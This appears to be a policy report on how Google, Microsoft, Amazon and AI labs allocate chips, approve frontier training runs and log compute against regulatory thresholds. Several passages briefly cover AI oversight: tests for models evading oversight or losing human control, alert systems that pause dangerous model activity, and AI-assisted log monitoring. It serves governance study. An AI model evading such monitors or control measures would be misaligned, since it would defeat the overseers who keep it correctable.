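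Ranking by benefit per GPU favours small projects with quick returns. Suppose one team expects to earn $6 million a year with 300 GPUs and another expects $2 million with 50. The second team is served first because it expects $40,000 per GPU, compared with $20,000 for the first, even though the first project would earn three times as much in total. Teams also have an obvious reason to make optimistic forecasts. DatacenterDynamics does not say whether Amazon later compares the forecasts with the results, although the usage records would make that easier.

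From July to December 2024, Amazon's retail business needed over 1,000 more P5 instances than it could get, according to DatacenterDynamics. An instance is a virtual server that AWS rents out, and each P5 has eight H100s, so the retail business was short more than 8,000 GPUs. An estimate on the online forum LessWrong put Amazon's whole stock at the equivalent of 250,000 to 400,000 H100s in late 2024. If that is about right, the shortage equaled only 2% or 3% of Amazon's stock. Amazon could have ended it by giving the retail business priority over some other user, but seems to have decided not to. A spokesperson later told Business Insider that the estimates in the documents were out of date and that the retail business had ample capacity.

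These documents describe chip allocation in more detail than anything Google or Microsoft has said publicly. They show requests, a ranking, usage by project and a rule for taking chips back, and a company that runs such a system must keep records of each. But Greenland served the retail business, so it is not evidence of how Amazon authorises the training of its own frontier models, such as the Nova family. A frontier run would also fit the scheme badly, because it needs thousands of GPUs at once and earns nothing until somebody builds a product on the finished model.

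The largest training cluster that DatacenterDynamics mentions was for a customer, Anthropic, which develops Claude. Amazon announced in December 2024 that it was building the cluster with hundreds of thousands of Trainium chips, which AWS designs itself. AWS will have a customer record for that work.

### AWS asks its own engineers to use less

In May 2026, AWS leaders told engineers at a meeting to save server capacity wherever they could so that customers would have enough, according to The Information's *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch*, published in August. The instruction covered servers with AI chips as well as those with ordinary processors. AWS also gave teams deadlines later in the year for reducing their use, and engineers began shutting down virtual servers they no longer needed.

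One engineer said it now took a few days to get servers that used to take a few hours, the longest waits in several years at the company. That account, like most of the report, concerns ordinary processors, and the report gives no figure for accelerators. The sources are anonymous, and only one of them describes what was said at the meeting.

AWS disputed that anything had changed. It said it still met "the overwhelming majority" of internal and external customers' computing needs and had always worked with its own teams to use servers efficiently. Amazon added that it gives employees the same advice it gives customers, such as moving to a smaller server if they have used less than 40% of their current one over four weeks.

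The two accounts are largely compatible, since advice to switch off idle machines could have stayed the same for years while managers became much more insistent about it. The deadlines matter most for allocation, and AWS's published reply doesn't address them. If The Information is right about them, an internal team at AWS can't count on keeping the capacity it has. However, AWS was mainly asking for servers that nobody was using, and a training run keeps its chips busy. Nothing in the report suggests that AWS took accelerators from Amazon's model developers.

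### Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance

US export controls restrict the supply of chips that Chinese companies have to divide. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and also sells cloud services, has been fairly open about its priorities. Its president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call in May 2025 that chips would go first to uses with an immediate return, such as advertising and content recommendation, and then to training its language models. He thought Tencent already had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models, partly because it had found that smaller clusters could produce good results.

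In November 2025 Tencent told analysts that it was giving its own use of AI chips priority over cloud customers, and that its cloud revenue would have grown faster with more chips. Hood said something similar about Azure two months later and gave a figure, which Tencent did not.

Alibaba was rationing GPUs among its customers at about the same time. On its earnings call that November, the company said it could not install servers as fast as orders were growing, and that it favoured customers who used its full range of cloud services over those who only wanted to rent GPUs. This policy ranks customers against each other, so it doesn't show how Alibaba prioritises them relative to the team that trains Qwen.

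ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also trains its own models and sells cloud services. It is a private company, so it doesn't have to answer analysts' questions about chips every quarter as Tencent and Alibaba do.

### The companies compared

The Information also reported in August that Google created a council of senior executives in 2025 to divide capacity between Cloud, DeepMind and its consumer products. Sundar Pichai did not mention the council in his account of the hour he spends on compute each week. The council is the only formal body for this purpose in the table below.

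| Company | Who decides | By what criterion | Can a grant be withdrawn? | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A council of senior executives, with Pichai closely involved | Frontier research first, then long-range plans for products and Cloud | Yes for internal teams, it seems; customers' contracts are "sacrosanct" | Good on priorities, from repeated public statements; weak on amounts |
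| Microsoft | Nadella, Hood and other senior executives, as far as is known | Own applications, then research, then Azure; long-run value across all businesses | Capacity moves within a quarter, but no known case of a team losing chips it needed; many customer contracts last for a GPU's whole life | Good on the order, from official transcripts; weak on how it works in practice |
| Amazon, retail business | Managers who run Project Greenland | Financial benefit per GPU, with some judgement | Yes, even after approval | Fairly good for 2024 and early 2025, from leaked documents; does not cover frontier training |
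| Amazon, engineers at AWS | AWS leadership | Free idle capacity for customers | Probably, given the deadlines for cuts | Modest: anonymous sources, and AWS denies any change |
| Tencent | Senior management, presumably | Immediate returns, then model training, with cloud customers lower | Unclear | Fair on the order, from 2025 earnings calls |
| Alibaba | Senior management, presumably | Among customers, those who use the full range of services | Unclear | Weak on in-house training, since the 2025 statement concerns customers |

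## Who approves a large training run, and what do they check?

A large training run can need two kinds of approval. Someone has to grant the chips, and someone may also have to judge whether the model is safe to train, use inside the company or release. The people who make these two decisions look at different evidence and leave different records.

Capacity approval gives a project a number of chips for a period. For a frontier model, it probably comes from the most senior executives, such as Google's council or Nadella and Hood at Microsoft. They have to weigh how much the run should improve the company's models against the work it would delay. Amazon's retail business, by contrast, mainly ranks its projects by financial return. The record of the approval is probably an entry in a capacity plan or quota system, listing the chip type, quantity and dates.

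Before giving safety approval, executives judge whether the risks of the next step with a model are acceptable. They rely on specialists' tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The process produces a test report and perhaps a signed decision, and companies sometimes publish a version of the report. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon's own staff tested what was then its most capable model in three high-risk areas. Such a report covers what the model can do and need not mention how many chips trained it.

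A project can be allocated chips without being cleared on safety grounds, or the reverse. In 2024, by Andrew Dai's account, Google researchers lost their chips to a large run, though they had not failed any safety review. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. A regulator who saw only OpenAI's capacity plan might have thought the run was going ahead.

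### From small experiments to a large run

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all published rules for testing models during development, but none seems to have published how it proposes a frontier training run, reserves chips for it or launches it. Outsiders have to rely on accounts of those steps from a few researchers and on what other companies do.

Researchers start with small models, which are cheap enough to train many times. They vary the data and the design, keep what works, and estimate how a much larger version would perform. The usual measure is loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as compute rises:

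loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute in FLOP, and the floor is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Researchers choose the constants a and b to fit their small runs. Suppose that runs of 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP end 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51 above the floor. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the gap to the floor by a fifth, so a run of 10^26 FLOP should end about 0.26 above it. An executive can then ask whether that improvement is worth a thousand times the compute of the largest small run.

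This kind of forecast is much less useful for a safety decision, because loss is an average over a great deal of text and doesn't show whether the larger model will be able to break into a computer network or will try to deceive its testers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

The researchers then have to request the chips. The closest thing to a published form is the request that Amazon's retail teams submit through Project Greenland, which includes evidence that the project is ready and an estimate of its benefits. A proposal for a frontier run would presumably also include the planned compute, the data, the forecast loss and the purpose. A single document containing all of this would be one of the most useful a regulator could request, but it is unknown whether hyperscalers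 produce one.

A large run needs thousands of chips at once, connected by a fast network, so managers usually have to clear a block of machines, which can displace other work. Google, Microsoft and Amazon haven't said who gives the final go-ahead, or whether anyone compares the job with the proposal before engineers launch it.

During the run, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and compare its loss with the forecast. If the loss is worse than forecast, they can stop the run, fix the problem and resume from an earlier checkpoint. Staff can also test checkpoints for dangerous abilities, and hyperscalers have published more about this step than any other. The size of the allocation may change during the run, as it did for MAI-Thinking-1, although nobody has reported who approved that change.

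A training run is harder to stop once it has started. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. A pause of that length on 60,000 chips would leave about 20 million chip-hours unused, unless the company could quickly find other work for the chips. That is about 15% of the estimated 130 million chip-hours for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Executives who learn of a problem halfway through therefore have a financial reason to continue that they did not have before the launch.

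### What the companies' safety frameworks require

Companies set out their rules on testing in what are usually called frontier safety policies, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company will take if a model acquires them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counts twelve companies that have published one. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among them, and none of the three requires a safety review before training starts.

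The main review in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes before a new frontier model's first external release. Google also checks versions of the model after post-training to see whether their abilities have risen enough to need another full review. If a model has a dangerous ability, the "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before release, but Google does not name the people or committee responsible.

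Google lets its researchers keep developing such a model without the safeguards it requires for release. Its one condition is that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) must be adequately secured. Someone who stole the weights could remove any safeguards built into the model.

The checks in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) start earlier, during pre-training, when Microsoft uses standard tests of reasoning, software engineering and other general abilities as early warnings. Models that do well enough go through a deeper assessment, and Microsoft rates each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. Before deployment, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, receive the results with a recommendation. The recommendation must include arguments that the risk is now low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it,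 and that the company can deploy the model securely.

To decide which models to test, Microsoft needs to know how much compute it has used. It tests every model covered by the frontier provisions of laws such as the EU's AI Act, which rely on FLOP thresholds. It also tests any model it has fine-tuned (trained further) with more than a third of the compute used in the original training. If another company built the model and Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

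MAI-Thinking-1's later reinforcement learning may have taken it over the European compute threshold, so the count can matter a great deal. For Microsoft to follow its own policy, someone there must keep a running total of compute, or at least a good estimate. This is fairly strong evidence that a compute record exists for its largest models, but it doesn't show that the record is precise or that anyone outside the development team checks it.

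Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* provides for tests "during training" but sets no dates or stages for them. If a model crosses one of Amazon's danger thresholds, the testers must tell the senior vice-president of the team that developed it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and make what Amazon calls a go/no-go decision. The vice-president presumably wants the launch to succeed, so it matters that the security officer and the lawyers also receive the report.

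Unlike the cloud companies, Anthropic is a stand-alone laboratory, and it buys much of its computing power from them. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions about developing or deploying models. Anthropic also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. These reports can cover models it uses only internally.

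| | Google, April 2026 | Microsoft, February 2026 | Amazon | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a safety review precede training? | No | No | No | No fixed review, but the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions |
| What triggers later reviews? | First external release; a large enough rise in ability; some high-risk internal uses | Set stages: during and after pre-training, after post-training, before deployment, then at least every six months | Tests during training; deployment; major updates | The regular risk report; release of a much more capable model; discovery that an internal model poses much greater risk |
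| Who decides? | An unnamed "governance function" | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Senior leadership | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the trust that helps oversee the company |
| What must staff write down? | A safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable, for the most dangerous abilities | Assumptions, methods, results and doubts about each deeper evaluation; a recommendation | A report on any threshold crossed; a safeguards evaluation; published information at launch | Risk reports, with a redacted public version; findings on reported breaches of the policy |

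Google mentions a "record of adherence" as one input to its yearly review of the policy, but doesn't describe what the record contains. In their main governance rules, none of the three hyperscalers commits to keeping its safety reviews for a set number of years. Amazon promises to keep records of who enters its data centres for at least ten years. A regulator could reasonably ask for a fixed period for records of decisions to train or release a frontier model too.

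The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises frameworks from five companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. Google's unnamed governance function is an example of unclear authority. Microsoft and Amazon, which are not among the five, are clearer about who decides, although "senior leadership" could still mean one person or many.

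### When the company is the first user

A gate at release guards against misuse by outsiders. It does less about use before release, when the company's own staff may be using the model to write software, run experiments or help train its successor. A company's most powerful model may be one that the public can't use. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A pause in releases does not by itself stop training or internal use.

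Google deals with part of this problem. If a model has shown enough skill at evading oversight or enough ability to speed up AI research, Google must review "high-risk internal deployments" of it before they begin. These include using the model to automate AI research or build the company's security systems. Google does not require the same safeguards against employees who might misuse a model to plan a cyberattack or make a weapon. It says background checks and limits on access already cover that risk.

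A model reaches one of Google's thresholds when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than before. It can reach this threshold only after people at the company have used it for research, so a review that waited until then would come too late to decide whether they should. Google has earlier warning levels that could prompt a review sooner. How well the system works depends on those levels, but Google doesn't publish the figures that trigger them.

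The gap looks wider at Amazon, where the firmest commitments in the company's framework concern public release. One of its three danger thresholds is the ability to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous models, and Amazon itself would be the obvious first user of such a model. Microsoft's rules apply before "deployment", but the company does not say whether that includes use by its own employees. Microsoft is still working out how to test for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

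Stand-alone laboratories have started to add checks earlier in the process. Anthropic's August 2026 report on its models' risks includes a section on its review before internal deployment. OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, before it allowed wider internal use of its Astra model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A hyperscaler could adopt the same three stages without giving any outsider a veto.

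### The argument over approval before training

The companies offer several reasons for not putting a general gate before training. Microsoft wants to focus on models that show early signs of danger and avoid burdening work on less capable ones. Google wants precautions to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic won't promise to stop on its own whenever risks are high because, it argues, if a careful company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That argument against acting alone is much weaker against a law that applies to every developer.

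A safety reviewer cannot test a model before it is trained, so the reviewer would have to judge the run from the results of smaller models, a forecast of the loss and a plan. With so little evidence, the reviewer might approve nearly everything or refuse a useful project on a guess.

The case for earlier approval became stronger in 2026, mainly because of events at OpenAI. A model may run code and use other software during reinforcement learning, so it can do harm before anyone has considered releasing it. After an incident involving Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI halted work on its research machines in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then found that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI moved training and evaluation work to more secure systems, and a significant number of jobs were still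 waiting in mid-August.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release them. On 28 September, OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It hopes the documentation will eventually resemble the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that AI models will be hard to analyse as rigorously.

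OpenAI's proposal applies to reinforcement learning, where testing beforehand is much more practical. Pre-training has already produced a model that staff can test, and they can also run a short period of reinforcement learning first to see how the model behaves, as OpenAI was doing while its largest run was on hold. It is therefore reasonable to object to a full safety review before pre-training because the model can't be tested yet, but that objection is weak before a large reinforcement-learning run.

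A lighter review might still make sense before pre-training. During pre-training, a model mostly learns to predict text and normally has no tools, so theft of the weights is probably a larger danger than anything the model does. A reviewer could check the planned compute, the security of the machines, the dates of the first tests and who has the power to stop the run. These checks don't require predicting what the model will be able to do. The review would also record the run's size in the safety file, so that it could be compared with the capacity plan.

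Such a rule would need a definition of a run. Developers often stop training, change something and resume, and a company could describe a very large project as a series of small ones. The rule would be harder to avoid if approval covered a project's total compute and the company needed a new decision before exceeding that amount. EU law already requires developers to notify the authorities when they know a model will cross the compute threshold, but it does not require them to get permission.

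In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. But he wants legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Evaluators inside a company could in principle see a proposed training run before it starts, even if the law gave them no power to block it.

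### Could a team start a large run without approval?

Quotas, which software can enforce automatically, are the most basic obstacle to an unapproved large run. A team with 500 chips has about 4.4 million chip-hours a year, so it would need about 30 years to use the 130 million chip-hours in the earlier estimate. A quota is a much weaker control on a group that already has tens of thousands of chips for approved work. The group could use them for a different run without asking for more, so someone still has to check what the chips are used for.

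A company can also require more than one person to authorise a large job. Amazon has two-person rules for its more sensitive operations and limits access to model systems to employees in particular permission groups. These are general security controls, and Amazon does not state whether launching a large training run counts as a sensitive operation. Requiring two approvers also provides little protection if both work on the same project and want the run to go ahead.

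Alerts can catch what the other controls miss if somebody has to act on them. In the system OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams at once. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI designed this system to detect dangerous behaviour by models, but a company could apply the same rule to a job that exceeds its approved size. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists a system called Control Room, announced in November, for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical development work in one place and have AI search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees.

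All these controls restrain teams but not the company's leaders, who can raise a quota, approve an exception or tell staff to ignore an alert. Outside checks would matter most for those decisions. Microsoft's framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight. Anthropic has promised to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The Google, Microsoft and Amazon frameworks do not include this commitment.

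## What do a company's logs record about a training run, and can they show its size?

A company's logs can usually show how many chips a training job held and for how long. They show less reliably how many operations the chips carried out, and they often can't show which jobs went into a particular model.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon don't seem to have published the logs of a frontier run. The best-documented schedulers are Borg, which runs much of Google's software, and Philly, which Microsoft built for training AI models. Google described Borg in 2015 and later released usage records from May 2019. Microsoft's published records come from late 2017, when a job on more than eight GPUs counted as large. These sources are still a reasonable guide to how scheduling works, but a poor guide to what a run on tens of thousands of chips looks like.

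### From a quota to a running job

To request a job in Philly, a user supplied the training code and the number of GPUs it needed, and the system added ordinary processors and memory in proportion to the GPUs (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019, *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*).

The scheduler next checks whether the team's quota covers the request. Borg admits a job only if the team has enough quota left, according to *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015). Managers set the quotas outside Borg when they plan how many machines Google needs. Borg's log can therefore show that a job fitted within a quota but not why the team had that quota. Philly gave each product group its own queue and a GPU quota, and jobs waited in the queue until enough GPUs were free.

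*Google Borg* (2017), a blog summary of the system, lists four priority bands for jobs, from highest to lowest: monitoring, production, batch and best-effort. A higher-priority job can take machines from a lower-priority one, even if Borg has to kill the lower-priority job. Google limits production quota to the machines that exist in a cluster, so it doesn't promise the same machine to two production jobs.

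A training job is harder to place than most other software because its chips exchange results after every step. They all have to start together, and they work faster if they are close to each other on the network. Philly's scheduler collected GPUs as they became free and waited two or three minutes for a full set that was close together. If it couldn't get one, it released the GPUs, waited two minutes and tried again. After a fixed number of failures, it used GPUs spread over more servers. For jobs on more than eight GPUs, about 98% of the delays arose because free GPUs were scattered around the cluster, and 2% because a group had used up its share.

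A running job can lose its chips. Philly lent a group's unused GPUs to other groups and could take them back once 90% of all GPUs were busy. The interrupted job could later continue from a checkpoint. AWS describes much the same arrangement in its current documentation for AWS Batch, a scheduling service. Each team's "quota share" works as a virtual queue that can lend out idle capacity and reclaim it by interrupting the borrower's jobs. AWS Batch is a product for customers, so its documentation is only weak evidence of how Amazon schedules its own frontier runs.

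About 30% of Philly's jobs failed or were killed. Programming errors were the most common cause of failure and usually showed up early, while faults in shared systems such as storage tended to appear much later. Philly retried a failed job a fixed number of times before marking it unsuccessful.

These retries make it hard to say what counts as one job. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021), a study of four newer clusters called Helios, found that the average Philly job lasted 17,398 seconds (just under five hours) if each attempt counted separately, and longer if all of a job's attempts counted as one. The difference would be greater for a frontier run. Meta recorded more than 400 unexpected interruptions, roughly eight a day, during 54 days of training its Llama 3.1 405B model on about 16,000 H100s. Depending on how the scheduler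 numbers restarts, such a run could appear in the log as one job or as hundreds. The total chip-hours are the same either way, so a regulator should ask for totals rather than the largest single job.

### What the logs contain

Jeon and colleagues had to combine three kinds of log to study Philly. The logs covered 96,260 jobs over 75 days on a cluster with thousands of GPUs. The table also includes priority, which Borg records, and the information such logs usually lack.

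| Source | Typical fields | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | User, team account, priority, chips requested, time of request, start, end, final status | How many chips the job held, and for how long |
| Hardware monitoring | Activity of processors, memory, network and GPUs, minute by minute | Whether the chips were busy |
| The job's own output | Progress messages, often including the loss; error messages | How the training went, and perhaps why it stopped |
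| Usually missing | Purpose, contents of the training data, name of the resulting model, safety approval | Why the company ran the job and what it produced |

A job's final status doesn't reliably show whether the model was any good. Philly marked a job "passed" if the program ran to the end, even if the model was useless. A researcher might kill a job because it had already produced a good enough model.

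Google's records from May 2019, which cover eight Borg clusters, have a similar problem. Borg ends many jobs when a job they depend on ends, so they can look like failures although nothing went wrong. The records are also of limited use for AI because they measure ordinary processors and memory, and Google replaced the names of users and jobs with codes.

Google's own staff can see much more. Verma and colleagues describe a searchable store of every job submission and its detailed resource use. Google used it to charge teams, investigate faults and plan capacity, so it had good commercial reasons to keep these records long before anyone proposed that regulators should read them. The 2015 paper doesn't show how Google records a modern TPU run or how long it keeps the details.

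### Connecting a job to a model

Companies can fill some of the gaps with two other kinds of software. An experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, stores the settings of each training job, often with the version of the code, the dataset and a graph of the loss. A model registry lists trained models and their versions, and can link each one to the job that produced it.

Suppose a scheduler's log shows that job 4812 held 8,000 chips for eleven days. The tracker's entry for job 4812 records the dataset and the checkpoint folder. The registry lists a model built from the last checkpoint in that folder. An auditor could trace the finished model back to the chips.

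This works only if the links are complete. A team might forget to enter the job number, copy a checkpoint to another folder, or use a different tracker from the one used for the earlier training. The registry might include only models that someone intended to release. Outsiders don't know which of these tools the hyperscalers use for frontier models, or how consistently they use them.

Storage logs may be a more reliable record of which jobs continue earlier training. Such a job has to read a checkpoint from storage, and the storage system can log which job opened the file without researchers having to write anything down. The company also has security reasons to track who copies a frontier model's checkpoints, because they are very large and valuable. But this use of storage logs is an inference from how training works, and no hyperscaler has described it.

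*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more complete log as part of a scheme for verifying a slowdown in AI development. A research job's entry would include its owner, chip type, GPU-hours, time window, code and datasets. It would also identify any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and the agent, if any, that started it. The last field matters because a researcher may now ask an agent to run experiments and never see the individual jobs.

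Even this log wouldn't directly show the size of a training run, because it has no field for the model that a research job produces. Dean and Larsen mainly want to know how much of a company's compute goes towards making AI more capable, which they can calculate by adding up jobs without assigning them to models. A regulator whose threshold applies to individual models would need that field, or would have to reconstruct it from the pointers.

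### From chip-hours to FLOP

Suppose the logs show that a company used 32,000 H100s for 90 days to train one model, which is about 69 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the job achieved 40% of that speed, the total was:

32,000 × 7,776,000 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just under a threshold of 10^26, which the run would cross at a utilisation of 40.6%. Developers of large models have mostly reported utilisation between 30% and 50%, so the same number of chip-hours can put a run above or below the threshold.

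The answer also depends on the precision of the numbers the chips multiply. An H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit numbers are less precise but often good enough for much of training.

| Utilisation | At the 16-bit peak | At the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.4 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 9.8 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

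An 8-bit run normally achieves a smaller share of its peak, partly because some steps still need higher precision, so the real gap is likely smaller than the gap in the table. A scheduler can run a job without information about its precision, so an auditor would have to look for that in the tracker or the code.

The monitoring system records GPU utilisation, but this is the wrong number to put into the formula. It usually measures the share of time in which a GPU is doing anything at all, and a GPU can be active 100% of the time while running at well under half its maximum speed. Jeon and colleagues found that Philly's GPUs were about 52% utilised on average while jobs held them. An auditor who used 52% for the run above would get an estimate of 1.3 × 10^26, which is over the threshold, even if the GPUs really averaged 40% of their maximum speed.

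Engineers usually calculate the utilisation in the formula from the speed of training. They multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations needed for each token, then divide by the combined peak speed of the chips. This gives a good figure, but it depends on the size of the model, so an auditor who accepts it is not estimating the run from hardware records alone.

Downtime causes a smaller error. The 90 days might include hours when the chips sat idle after a failure, while the engineers measured utilisation only when training was running normally. If the job was down for 5% of the time, the total falls from 9.8 × 10^25 to 9.3 × 10^25.

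The auditor doesn't always need to know the utilisation. No job can run faster than its chips' peak speed, so an H100 run at 16-bit precision needs at least 28 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 FLOP. With 8-bit numbers the minimum is 14 million. A complete log showing 10 million chip-hours would therefore prove that a run on H100s stayed under the threshold. Logs are much more useful for showing that a small run is under the threshold than for classifying a run close to it.

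### Estimating from the model and its data

The other common method is the rule of thumb from the MAI-Thinking-1 estimate, 6 × active parameters × tokens, which does not use data about the chips. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. The formula leaves out some of the calculation, especially for very long texts, but it is usually a good approximation for pre-training.

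The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a developer use either method to estimate its training compute, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. For the run of 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that allows a true figure from about 7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but under a threshold of 10^26 the estimate would be too imprecise to show whether the run had crossed it.

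Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to compare the two methods. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported 30.84 million H100-hours and a utilisation of roughly 40%, so the hardware method gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more. Some of the difference could come from downtime and work repeated after failures, which the hardware method includes and the formula leaves out.

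The formula is easy to misuse with models that activate only some of their parameters for each token. Using all of MAI-Thinking-1's trillion parameters gives 2 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly thirty times the correct figure.

An auditor could use each method to check the other. At 40% utilisation, the roughly 8,000 GB200 GPUs that Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1 would need about ten days for its 7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. If the scheduler's log recorded thirty days, then either utilisation was only about 13% or the company had left out part of the training. Low utilisation could have an innocent explanation, but the auditor would know to ask about the discrepancy. The comparison is more useful because different people normally keep the two sets of records, with the infrastructure team running the scheduler and the researchers recording the model's design and data.

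### Which jobs belong to one model?

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows which jobs to count. In practice, deciding which jobs to count may cause more error than utilisation does. The next table shows an invented project, with a running total in the last column.

| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Steps repeated after failures | 0.3 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
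| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| Writing synthetic training data with an older model | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| An abandoned first attempt | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Smaller experiments | 8.0 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Training the older model | 9.0 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

The total varies almost fivefold depending on which work is counted, even though the chip-hours are not in dispute. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier developers both count more than pre-training. The EU Act refers to work intended to improve a model before deployment, and gives synthetic data and fine-tuning as examples. California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under either law, the project's total would probably fall near the middle of the table, close to 10^26 operations.

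Whether to count a failed run's compute should depend on what the researchers kept. If they resumed from an earlier checkpoint, the compute used before that checkpoint helped produce the final model. If they started from scratch, they kept only what they had learned. The scheduler's log would look much the same in both cases, so an auditor would need to know which checkpoint, if any, the new run loaded.

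Experiments are harder to assign to a single model because their results can improve every model that a company trains afterwards. They also use much of the compute. Egan and Heim estimate that a whole project takes two to four times the compute of the training itself, which implies that experiments and other development work use at least as much as the final run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the final runs of OpenAI's released models took only a minority of the company's research compute in 2024. No comparable figure seems to be public for Google, Microsoft or Amazon. If the same pattern holds at those companies, a research division's total chip-hours would greatly overstate the size of its largest model.

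Reinforcement learning includes running a model as part of training it. The model attempts a problem, often many times, and then learns from the attempts. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes six. If researchers use only a quarter of the tokens for learning, each token produced takes two operations per parameter for the attempt and an average of 1.5 for learning, so producing attempts uses about 57% of the compute. The scheduler may list the jobs that produce attempts as inference, the term for running a finished model, and may even place them on different chips. An auditor who searched only for training jobs would then miss more than half of the compute used for reinforcement learning.

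Synthetic data creates the same difficulty over a longer period. One team might use an older model to write practice problems in March, and another might train on them in September. Dean and Larsen would add a field to each inference entry, for both customer and in-house use, showing whether the output is used for training. This would cover cases in which a company trains on answers it originally produced for a paying customer. Those chip-hours appear in a customer record and contribute to an in-house model, but the company would have used them even if it had never trained on the answers.

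A company can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation. The small model may need little compute because much of the learning already took place when the larger one was trained. If the larger model belongs to another company, the developer's logs contain nothing about how it was trained. Counting the larger model's full training toward each small model would also be odd, since a company that distilled ten small models from it would count the same run ten times.

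Successive versions of a model can share compute in a similar way. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The most natural explanation is that all three came from the same pre-training run, or very similar ones, and that later training accounts for most of the difference in scores. If they shared a run, each model's compute total should include it, but adding the three totals would count it three times.

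### Most Claude models used less than 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published a rare statement about the size of a leading developer's training runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

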